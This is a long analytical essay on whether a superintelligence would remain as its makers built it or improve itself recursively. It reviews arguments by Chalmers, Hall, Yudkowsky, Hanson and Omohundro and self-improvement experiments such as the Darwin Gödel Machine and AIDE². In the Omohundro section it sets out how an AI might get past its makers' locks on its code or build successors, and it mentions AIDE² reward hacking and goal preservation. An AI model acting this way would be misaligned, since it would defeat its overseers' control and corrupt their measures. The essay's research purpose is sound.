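Chalmers has another argument, about what S's makers could do rather than what S could do. It applies even if S takes no part in AI research.

He calls a method of making intelligent systems extendible if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. In his argument, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is again one more intelligent than any human:

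1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produced it, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless a defeater intervenes.

The second and third premises follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. Chalmers gives two examples of methods that may not be extendible. One is biological reproduction, the only method so far that reliably makes human-level intelligence. He points out that better sex does not produce more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might one day make the method extendible. The other is brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Once the simulation is accurate, making it more accurate does not make the mind more intelligent.

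Chalmers replies that even if emulation itself gives people no way to go beyond human-level AI, it would soon help them find one. They could run emulated researchers on faster hardware or in large groups, alter the emulated brains, or use the simulations to learn how thinking works. The argument holds if the first AI comes from an extendible method or one that soon leads people to an extendible method. He thinks both are plausible because, if AI is possible at all, people should be able to create it through learning or artificial evolution, and they can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

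The AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized Chalmers's argument on the grounds that no method extends without limit. Chalmers accepts this but replies that the step from AI to AI+ needs only a small, finite extension. To get from AI+ to superintelligence, he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods, which is a separate claim with its own support.

A critic complained, in a write-up published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, that David Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++ in one of his talks. The critic also took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way, which would make the argument nearly empty. In his published paper, Chalmers defines all three terms and restricts defeaters to things that stop systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A ceiling on intelligence is therefore not a defeater, and a ceiling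 at the human level would make the first premise false.

Chalmers sees little reason to believe that people's capacity to create intelligence stops exactly at the human level, because two unrelated limits would then have to coincide. That argument is about the step from human level to just above it, but S could be the limit of its makers' method without any such coincidence. They would presumably keep extending the method until it stopped producing improvements, and S is whatever they had at that point. It is therefore easier to believe that a method would reach its limit at a superintelligence than at a human-level AI.

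If the makers stopped for some other reason, such as cost or caution, their method could still produce a more capable system. S would stay exactly as they built it, but they could make it obsolete the next year by building a better one without its help.

### Whether human-level ability implies unlimited improvement

Being able to build a better system doesn't imply being able to keep building better systems forever, though the two are easily conflated in the contradiction objection. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, distinguishes such claims. If people can, given enough time, build an AI equal to a human, that AI could then build another equal to itself, but it doesn't follow that either AI could improve without limit.

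In the theory of computation, any computer above a fairly low threshold can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. This property is called universality. Hall asks whether learning ability has a similar threshold, and uses the same word for it.

One argument against universality is that known learners have limits. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. Humans learn in fixed phases and settle into a stable adult understanding, and none has ever shown runaway self-improvement. AM and Eurisko, two discovery programs by Douglas Lenat, came closer than most to open-ended learning but then stalled. Yudkowsky had named Eurisko as the best existing example of a seed. A theoretical argument is that every learner needs a built-in bias about which patterns to expect, and a stronger bias speeds up learning but narrows what the learner can discover.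 A learner fast enough to be useful would therefore always be too narrow to be universal.

Hall offers evolution as a counterexample. Evolution also searches for improvements and builds on its own results, so by the reasoning applied to AM it should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, which suggests that some technique keeps the search manageable as the structures grow. Hall finds the argument from science most compelling. Individual scientists get stuck in the outlook they were trained in, but science as a whole shows no sign of an upper bound, because somebody eventually tries a different outlook that fits. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that imitates the scientific community, so universality is possible.

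Hall therefore puts the threshold close to the human level, but perhaps just above the average person. He wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. These numbers are rough, since he takes 140 from the scores of research scientists and admits that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. Still, the AI with an IQ of 100 is a useful example of a machine that works tirelessly but never improves itself. Hall estimates that ten years of hardware progress would let the same human-level software run 1,000 times as fast, enough to read a book in a second and produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

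His argument from science also gives a better reason than stupidity for S to stall. Ten thousand copies with the same weights share the same biases, so they lack much of the diversity of thought in a scientific community. The owners could give the copies different instructions and reading, which would help somewhat. If the next advance in AI requires abandoning an assumption that training has built into every copy, S might miss it for years. But people could still supply the occasional idea, and S could then do the rest.

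Hall concluded that any takeoff would be slow, partly because he expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI in 2007. Programming has since been among the first professional skills that language models acquired. This makes a superintelligence that is especially weak at AI design look even less likely than it did when Hall wrote.

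### Routes to a machine that arrives finished

A pre-built superintelligence also has to come into existence somehow, and for a long time Yudkowsky thought the realistic way was through a seed AI. The "default" scenario in his *Creating Friendly AI* was a single AI, designed for self-improvement, that becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology about as fast as the physical work allows. He wrote that he chose this scenario because he thought it was the most likely and the safest to plan for.

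Writing a superintelligence by hand is the least promising alternative. Hall quotes Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, could produce an intelligent program in fifty years if they threw nothing away. Turing preferred to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, which Hall reckons would take less than 1% of the effort. Hall adds that an adult mind can still learn and form new concepts. Programmers building a finished mind would therefore have to program those abilities anyway, and might as well do that first and let the machine learn the rest.

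In large-scale training, people write the learning process and don't have to understand the weights it finds. The early case for a seed AI overlooked this possibility. Soares writes that in 2003, when neither deep learning nor anything else worked well, it was reasonable to think that progress would require understanding intelligence, and that anyone who understood it could write a small, clean program and let it take over improving itself. Instead, people found fairly crude methods that produced a lot of intelligence without much understanding. Soares wrote in 2022 that the big lesson of the previous decade was that humans "might be able to fumble their way" to a very powerful AI before it does much self-improvement. He still thinks it plausible that the first general reasoners could get a large boost from working on their own design.

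Soares also maintains that early talk of self-improvement was mainly meant to show that AI would leave humans far behind, rather than to forecast how people would build it. A reader's comment on the post disputes this history. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, had planned to build a seed AI, so the idea was part of its programme as well as its rhetoric. Soares agrees that a seed was Yudkowsky's top guess at the time, but the method that worked was training.

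The disputed example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It began with the rules and no human games. A single neural network suggested promising moves, a search procedure looked ahead from them to find better ones, and training made the network more likely to suggest the moves the search found. The program then played itself again with the improved network. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, stressed that it became superhuman after three days of this and was the strongest version of AlphaGo yet, although DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go. In about two years, computer Go had gone from programs that couldn't come close to beating a professional to programs far better than any human. Yudkowsky attributed this to people improving and simplifying the design, and concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement"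 to get gains that look like a sudden takeoff, or "foom".

Yudkowsky was continuing an argument with the economist Robin Hanson that had started on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their disagreement about whether one small project could improve so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart gathered a skilled team to do that, and in 1968 he showed the public its first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. His team never came close to overtaking the rest of the world, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community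 of makers and users.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against this, since one laboratory with a simple design had beaten the accumulated knowledge of a whole culture. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that one more did not show that simple tools would suffice for work as varied as the whole economy. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. On the evidence available in 2017, Hanson had the stronger argument on this point. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo commented on the forum copy of Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as of AlphaGo Zero. These language models had a simple, standard design and used a great deal of computing power, and they beat many specialised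 programs without any extra training for the task. Text covers far more of human life than Go does, so Hanson's reply is less convincing for these models.

AlphaGo Zero arguably improved itself, since it learned from its own games, and its games and weights got better together. But people wrote its learning procedure, which stayed the same throughout its three days of training. When training stopped, the network stayed at the strength it had reached. So for Go, at least, people have already built a superhuman system that stays at the ability it had when finished. Doing the same for virtually all intellectual work would be a far larger job. Companies attempting it now use earlier models to help, but a system can still be pre-built if AI helped build it.

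Brain emulation would come closest to a finished product. It requires no theory of intelligence, only an accurate copy of a brain, and the copy might be no more able than the original person to design something more intelligent than itself. But an emulation starts at the human level. Calling emulations a superintelligence would mean counting their speed and number as ability, which Chalmers's definitions do not. He is nevertheless drawn to doing so. In reply to McDermott, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he judges that it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. A large, fast population of emulations could come near that without any of them being more intelligent than a human. Its effect on the economy would have to be calculated.

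Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed a route to superintelligence without any single superintelligent machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a growing collection of AI services, each built for a bounded task such as translation, engineering design or proving theorems. Together they could do nearly everything people want done, at a superhuman level, with no one agent in charge. This is close to what we would expect from Hanson's picture of many toolmakers. Even if each service were fixed on delivery, the collection would keep changing, because it includes the service of developing new services. Drexler expects AI to speed up AI research in this way rather than through a machine that rewrites itself. To turn his collection into a pre-built superintelligence, somebody would have to leave out the services that do AI research and stop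 human engineers from adding to the rest. It would then be superhuman at virtually everything except AI design, a gap that seemed odd in a single mind but is not odd in a collection of separate tools.

### Motives for and against self-improvement

A file of weights will be the same in a century if nobody trains it further and the disks are maintained. S therefore stays as built unless it gets itself changed or somebody else changes it.

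The best-known argument that a pre-built superintelligence would change itself comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). For almost any goal a system might have, such as winning at chess or curing malaria, some changes to its own software would make it better at reaching that goal, and the benefits would last for its entire future. A system that chooses actions by how well they serve its goal will therefore look for such changes and make them, even if nobody gave it the goal of improving itself.

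Omohundro doubted that makers could easily stop a system from modifying itself. If they lock it out of its own code, the lock becomes another obstacle to its goal, and a capable system is good at getting past obstacles. If they build in a revulsion against changing its own code, a better design would still have advantages, and the system could get them by building an improved version of itself as a separate machine. An aversion only to editing itself would therefore not reliably prevent a pre-built superintelligence from creating successors.

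The opposing argument also assumes that S chooses what serves its goal. A successor with a different goal could be disastrous for S's goal, and more so the more capable it was. If S is a trained network, it may be no better than its makers at working out a goal from billions of weights, so it would have the same problem with a successor that people have with S. Omohundro also argued that systems will usually try to protect their goals from change. Chalmers allows that AI+ systems might decline to create successors because they are intelligent enough to see that doing so isn't in their interests.

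A little arithmetic shows when each consideration wins. Suppose S expects to achieve an amount v of what it values if it stays as it is. A more able successor would achieve w if it shared S's goal and nothing if it did not, and S gives probability p to its sharing the goal. Building the successor pays when

p × w > v, or p > v/w

If a successor would achieve ten times as much, S should build it if the chance is above 10%. But if S can achieve 95% of what any successor could, it should hold back unless it is more than 95% sure. Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest for open-ended goals, such as discovering as much mathematics as possible, and weak for a modest goal that S can nearly fulfil itself. If a hostile successor would do worse than nothing, the required chance is higher.

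S could also get more done by asking for faster chips or more copies of its own weights, which would put its goal at much less risk than modifying itself would. An early, weak system gains far more from being improved than from being copied. The reverse could be true for a superintelligence, which is one reason to think it might choose to stay as it is.

All of this assumes that S has goals about the future. Chalmers considers building AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. Omohundro's argument barely applies to such a machine, and if its owners were responsible, it could be a superintelligence with no interest in its own ability. Chalmers doubts this would last because he expects someone to build systems with goals eventually, if only by emulating a brain.

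Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters, whether in machines or in people, are the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. Some of his evidence suggests that people would find it hard to hold back. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might try to stop AI research of this kind, the consensus was that it would not, because stopping would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, the AI researcher Jeff Clune says he believes humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, and gives that as a reason for trying to make it safe. Chalmers thinks a single AI intent on creating greater AI would be enough to start the process only if it is the first above the human level. If others reach that level before it, they may be able to keep it in check.

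S could do the checking itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat above the human level that would watch for attempts to build anything more able and prevent them until people understand the risks better. This pre-built machine would remain the most able one by force. Chalmers takes the idea seriously but sees a timing problem. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so by the time it is ready, somebody will probably have an ordinary AI one level higher. Only enormous worldwide coordination could avoid that, and one breakaway project would defeat it.

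## Testing whether a system improves itself

Whether a machine stays as its makers built it is partly a matter of observation. Researchers now call many systems self-improving, including agents that keep notes, agents that rewrite their own tools and models that help train other models. Only some of these abilities would stop a superintelligence from counting as pre-built. Four steps help to sort them:

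1. Name what changes: the system's notes and memory, its scaffold, its weights, the method that trains it, or a successor.
2. Find out who chooses each change, and who or what checks that it helped.
3. Find out whether the change speeds up later improvement or only raises the score on a task.
4. Run several rounds and see whether the gains grow, hold steady or fade.

Changes to the same part of a system can differ in significance. An agent that saves notes about its customers and one that saves notes on how to rewrite its own instructions both change their memory, but only the second might get better at improving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review that covers robots, therefore grades the evidence of self-improvement rather than the part that changes. The lowest level is adaptation that lasts only for the current task. The second is a lasting gain in ability, the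 third is a revised improvement procedure that later versions inherit, and the highest is a demonstration that the revised procedure achieves larger gains than the old one.

On the second step, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks anyone who claims autonomous improvement to specify how much people take part and where. People may have written the test that determines which changes are kept, even if they play no part in any individual change. The test also needs protection, because a system that can alter it can raise its score without improving.

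For the third step, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a usable criterion. A system produces recursive gain when it helps to make a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. An evaluator could check this by giving the original improver and the version after ten rounds the same system to work on, with the same budget and a test that neither has seen. The evaluator could also repeat the whole experiment using the original improver throughout. If the second run goes as well as the first, the changes made the system better at its task but no better at making improvements.

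A test of self-improvement needs several rounds because a single gain could be luck. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), researchers gave leading models repeated rounds of practice at chess, Go, Hex and the computer game NetHack, and tested them on games held back from practice. Some models kept improving, while others stayed close to their initial level. Gains often carried over only partly to harder or unfamiliar conditions. A high final score can mean that the agent was strong to begin with, so evaluators need the starting score. They also need to know the resources used in each round.

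### The Gödel machine as the ideal case

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a system that would pass all these checks by logic alone. It is a program that contains a complete description of its own code and a formal statement of its goal. While the program runs, part of it searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve the goal better than keeping the current code and continuing to search. The program makes the rewrite only after finding such a proof. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

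A Gödel machine chooses and checks its own changes, and because it checks them by proof, no experiment is needed. The proof must also include the rewrite's effect on later rewrites, so it covers the third step in advance. However, the machine may not improve itself many times. If it never found a second provable improvement, it would from then on be as fixed as a pre-built machine.

Nobody can run today's AI by proving each change beneficial before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. They give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which looks like an obvious improvement but may help or hinder the agent depending on the task and how the underlying model was trained. A proof would need a formal account of how a model with billions of weights will use the tool. Researchers therefore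 make a change, measure the result and keep the change if it works. This gives less certainty than a proof, since a rewrite that does better on a hundred test problems may do worse on the next hundred.

### Systems that rewrite their own scaffolds

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind with a language model, described in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program, the seed improver, that prompts GPT-4 for several better versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores highest. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and used the result for the next round. They scored each improver by how well it improved solutions to a test problem, which was to find a hidden rule in strings of bits when some of the labels were wrong.

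The seed improver scored 61% with GPT-4, and the average rose over one to three rounds. An improver from the fourth round also did better than the seed on five problems it had not been optimised for. It scored 75.1% against the seed's 21.2% on one of them, a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT, but only 22.1% against 20.6% on another. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell over the rounds, as each bad rewrite damaged the tool that made the next one. GPT-4 never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues do not call the result full recursive self-improvement. They also note that an improver that is better at the test problem is not necessarily better at improving itself.

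The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the idea to a whole coding agent. Each round, the procedure picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code adequately. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real repair tasks from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a problem and choose among them.

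The experiment included the comparison required in the third step. When the researchers had the original agent do all the rewriting, gains came early but soon tapered off. This is good evidence that the rewritten agents were better at making improvements, at least for code. The evolved scaffold also stayed useful after a change of model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

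Rewriting code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting itself. The same would not hold for an agent that learned to write poetry. The follow-up paper, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), therefore made the improvement procedure editable too, including a step that was handwritten and fixed in the earlier system. The researchers let agents improve at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then gave the evolved improvers a new task, building agents that grade olympiad mathematics. The improvers still worked well and accounted for nearly all of the benefit that carried over, so the skill of improving agents had transferred separately from skill at the original tasks. The researchers add that they have not established self-accelerating improvement, since the models, tests and range of tasks never changed.

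The benefit of a better improver varies. In *SelfSearch* (2026), keeping the original improver lowered the final success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and by 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. Removing the records of earlier attempts lowered it by 2.1 and 2.9 points respectively, so in that system the records mattered at least as much as a better improver.

The most thorough test from late 2026 is AIDE², which improves an agent that does AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, started with a simplified agent that repeatedly edits a piece of code to raise a score. A second agent rewrote the first one's code, and each new version worked through a set of research tasks on a fixed budget. The system kept a rewrite only if it raised the average score on data that the agent being revised never saw.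 Over eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company developed by hand over two years scored 0.749.

Keeping the highest of many noisy grades will push the record up by luck alone, so results on four benchmarks that had no part in the selection are better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one from step 85 on two of the four, so it is uncertain how much the last rewrites added. The final agent was also less prone to reward hacking (raising the measured score without doing the job), with the rate falling from 55% to 32% on a separate set of tasks.

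AIDE² is weaker evidence of recursion than its title suggests. The same human-built agent did all the rewriting in the main run, so the seven improvements did not make the rewriter any better. The improvements also did not come faster over time. The accepted rewrites were at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Srikanth and colleagues also tried using one of the discovered agents as the rewriter. It produced improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was a better rewriter than the human-built agent, and more runs were too expensive.

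### Systems that improve the training of models

A scaffold can only draw out what the weights already contain. AlphaEvolve and Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" worked on the training of models instead.

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic evaluators score them, and the best become the starting point for further proposals. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a way to run one heavily used routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini models therefore helped to speed up the training of Gemini models, but only slightly. The two figures imply that the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved only about 5%, and larger gains have to come from other parts of the process. AlphaEvolve also reduced the work on such routines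 from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which could matter more than the 1% if it applies to enough of the process.

Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, set a coding agent to speed up the training of a small language model. Kahn reports in *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and that the agent could edit only the training file, not the data preparation or the evaluation.

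The agent was tuning a smaller, less capable model than the one that powered it, so nothing it found made it a better researcher. Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good model designs that companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that older search methods were far weaker, since his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Both sides can be right, because the model running the search stays the same however strong the search is. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to apply the method to its own models, which would then be helping to improve their successors.

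The table applies the four steps to the main experiments.

| Experiment | What changed | Who chose and checked | Better at improving? | Course over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Scaffold | GPT-4 proposed; researchers' test problem decided | Only indirect evidence | Rose over 1–3 rounds; fell with weaker models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Agent proposed; coding benchmarks decided | Yes, for code | Kept rising over 80 rounds |
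| Hyperagents | Scaffold, including the improvement procedure | Agent proposed; fixed tests decided | Yes, and the skill transferred | Gains built up across runs; no proof of acceleration |
| AIDE² | Scaffold | Fixed human-built agent proposed; hidden scores decided | Inconclusive | 7 of 99 rewrites kept, at no faster pace |
| AlphaEvolve | Training code for successors | People chose the problem; automatic evaluators decided | Slightly, through cheaper training | One gain of 1% |
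| Autoresearch | Training code for a different, smaller model | Agent proposed; locked evaluation decided | No | About 20 of 700 changes kept in two days |

No system in any of the six redesigned its own weights, and people set the measure of success in all of them. A superintelligence that could do only what these systems did could still improve its scaffold for a while, and that alone would mean it was not pre-built in the strict sense. Nobody knows how far it could get with fixed weights, because nobody has run such an experiment on anything above human level.

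### Whether a system must understand itself

The seed AI proposed in 1999 was supposed to understand its own code. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang treat that requirement as a possible barrier to self-improvement. They start from von Neumann's observation that most machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, but above some critical level of complexity, a machine can build others at least as complex as itself. His design for a self-copying machine needed a working body and a description of that body, which the machine both follows and copies.

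The paper's equivalent for self-improvement is introspection, which it defines as a program's ability to simulate its own operation. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does, as if e had access to its own source code. If f turns a program into one that simulates it for a limited number of steps, then e simulates itself. If the new program also evaluates the simulation and rewrites the code accordingly, then e examines and improves itself.

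Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure. They call the point at which a system acquires it the introspection threshold. They would have an evaluator look for four abilities:

- building a model of its own processing;
- running that model on imagined inputs to predict its own behaviour;
- comparing the predictions with what it actually does;
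- changing itself to correct the differences.

One practical test is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model that has learned from the first one's record. If it doesn't, its apparent self-knowledge may be no more than an outsider could infer. Of the studies the paper reviews, one found that models predict themselves better, but another, covering 21 models, found no such advantage. The paper concludes that current models have "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable self-knowledge. Even a model with access to its own weights could not read them all at once, because they far exceed the amount of text it can process.

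The formal result holds for a self-contained program that can reach every possible version of itself by directed changes. Useful improvement may require much less. Evolution produced better brains without any organism simulating itself, and in the paper's own account, von Neumann's machines evolve through random errors in the copied description. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved for 80 rounds with a model that, according to the paper, falls short of the threshold. As the paper notes, it relied on outside benchmarks, so the threshold may matter most for systems that must improve without them. A superintelligence below the threshold could still train successors, as people do, so failing the four tests would not show that it is safely limited to its current abilities.

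### Separating recursion from fast progress

A laboratory's models can improve quickly because AI is helping to build them, or because the laboratory has hired more people and bought more chips. The benchmark scores may look the same in both cases. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a framework for telling them apart. It treats the whole development process as the thing that improves, with people included, and asks whether a small advance in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller one in the next cycle. The answer depends on a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic:

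R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a small advance would raise the productivity of later research if none of the gain were lost. χ is the share of that gain that reaches the successor after testing, integration and training. σ is how much harder the same advance makes further progress by using up the easier ideas. Suppose an advance would make later research 3% more productive, two thirds of that gain reaches the successor, and further progress becomes 1.5% harder. Then R is 2/1.5, or about 1.3, and the effect grows from cycle to cycle. If further progress became 2.5% harder instead, R would be 2/2.5, or 0.8, and the effect would fade.

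In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove recursion, and a process with R above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. Feedback can also help a great deal while R stays below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios where this happens, superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. That figure is not a forecast, because the inputs are illustrative and nobody has measured them directly. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

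An evaluator using this framework would spend less time on benchmark scores and more on the development process. They would estimate how much a better AI raises research output when staff and chips are held constant, what fraction of the AI's contributions end up in the next model, how long a cycle takes and how quickly progress is getting harder. Burtsev measures ability by the fall in the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Looking at one company may not be enough, because if laboratories learn from one another, R can exceed 1 for the industry while staying below 1 in every laboratory.

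The formula also describes a pre-built superintelligence whose owners forbid it to help with AI research. Its a could be enormous, because it would be a superb AI researcher, but its χ would be zero, because none of its research would reach a successor. If the ban failed and even a small share of the system's ideas reached the next training run, a large enough a could bring R above 1.

### Common errors

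Learning is the change that people most often mistake for self-improvement. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero to introduce the prospect of machines that rewrite themselves, but that program's learning procedure never changed, and getting better at Go did not make it better at designing a learning procedure. Likewise, a model that remembers a user's preferences does not change how it learns. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) draws the distinction by asking whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A system can be extremely capable without making such changes, so a pre-built superintelligence could be allowed to take notes without becoming a seed AI.

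Evaluators can also mistake a test's maximum score for the limit of a system's ability. Suppose an agent scores 50%, then 75%, then 87.5%. It is halving its errors every round, but its progress seems to be slowing because the 100% ceiling shrinks its gains from 25 points to 12.5. An evaluator should switch to harder problems before concluding that a system has stalled.

A system can also plateau for a long time on an open-ended problem without having reached its limit. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that can revise its own search procedure. On one geometry problem, it went 35 attempts without a new record, then changed how it allocated computing time and began making progress again. On another, it went 41 attempts before progress resumed after a revision. It never got past a third plateau, on a task called Cloudcast, where its own diagnostics showed that different designs reached the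 same costs. The timing suggests that the revisions helped, but persistence alone might have produced some of the new records, and only a run without revisions could rule that out.

The last error is to overlook the work people do. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions, even though the system appears to need only a problem statement, a starting program and a way to score results. A chart of scores by round doesn't show their choices. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the state of the art as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Measurements inside the companies show that models have taken on more of the work since then, but an evaluator still has to ask who decided which parts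 to improve.

### What the "self" is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio objects that talk of recursive self-improvement leaves the "self" undefined when a model, its tools, its graders and its engineers all take part. Every loop relies on an automatic signal in place of human judgement, and is only as good as that signal. Salvaggio also doubts that the loop can keep going, because without fresh variety it will converge on the same ideas, the same reason that copies of one superintelligence might stall.

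*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the "self" in "self-improvement" means only that the process feeds back into itself, and "auto-improvement" would do as well. The idea doesn't require a single AI with a single identity, but Salvaggio is right that where we draw a system's boundary can change whether it counts as improving itself, as it does for a company and its models. In the main AIDE² run, the agent that got better did not improve itself, because another agent rewrote it. If the system includes both agents, however, it can be said to have improved one of its own parts.

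The doubt about variety is empirical, and the experiments partly support it. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when the researchers discarded its archive and let each agent build only on the latest version, because one bad rewrite then held back every later version. With the archive, it kept improving instead of collapsing into repetition. A designer can evidently supply some variety, but that experiment used a benchmark to reject failures throughout.

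Salvaggio's best evidence comes from work with no such benchmark. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could build the experimental setup, but they did badly at deciding which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle the question, and when to abandon an approach and start again. People made those decisions in advance in every experiment in the table, so success in those experiments does not show that an AI could make them itself. A superintelligence would by definition be good at such decisions, so its owners could not count on this weakness to keep it from improving itself.

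## Calculating growth from a mind that is copied but never improved

Suppose the owners of a pre-built superintelligence keep it from improving, and it never helps anyone build a more able AI. They can still run more copies of it, run each copy faster, and give the copies better tools and machinery. Economists have long studied how an economy grows as it gains workers, machines and technology, and their equations do not require any worker to become more intelligent. The same equations can therefore show how much growth could come from more and faster copies alone.

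How growth changes depends on what work the copies take over. If they only produce goods, the economy can grow very fast but at a constant rate, but growth can keep accelerating if they also do research. Both results are easy to derive but rest on disputed assumptions about human work, raw materials and construction.

### Copying, speed and coordination

Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, and an employer can't duplicate a good worker, but copying a trained AI requires only another computer. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that copying spreads the cost of training over every copy and lets owners duplicate their best system instead of recruiting from people of varying ability.

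This could matter a good deal in research, where average ability seems to fall as more people enter the field. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, cites two estimates of the effect of adding researchers. The first implies that doubling the number of researchers eventually raises productivity by about 26%. The second, which assumes that new researchers are as able as existing ones, implies about 52%.

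The owners could also use the same chips to run fewer copies faster. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so a thousand of them make less than a thousand times the progress of one. If progress rises with the square root of their number, they make only about 32 times as much. A single copy thinking a thousand times as fast would avoid this duplication, but would get the full speedup only on work that consists entirely of thinking.

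Copies may also coordinate better than people do. Trammell and Korinek note that a human brain exchanges information with the outside world very slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into larger, closely connected systems. But the copies would share blind spots.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff described how such a workforce could multiply itself, a process that Chalmers later called a population explosion. Artificial researchers make computers cheaper, so the same budget pays for more artificial researchers, who make computers cheaper still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this a "labour explosion" because the researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. Ord also credits Solomonoff with an early version of a method used in recent models, which count AI labour as computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it.

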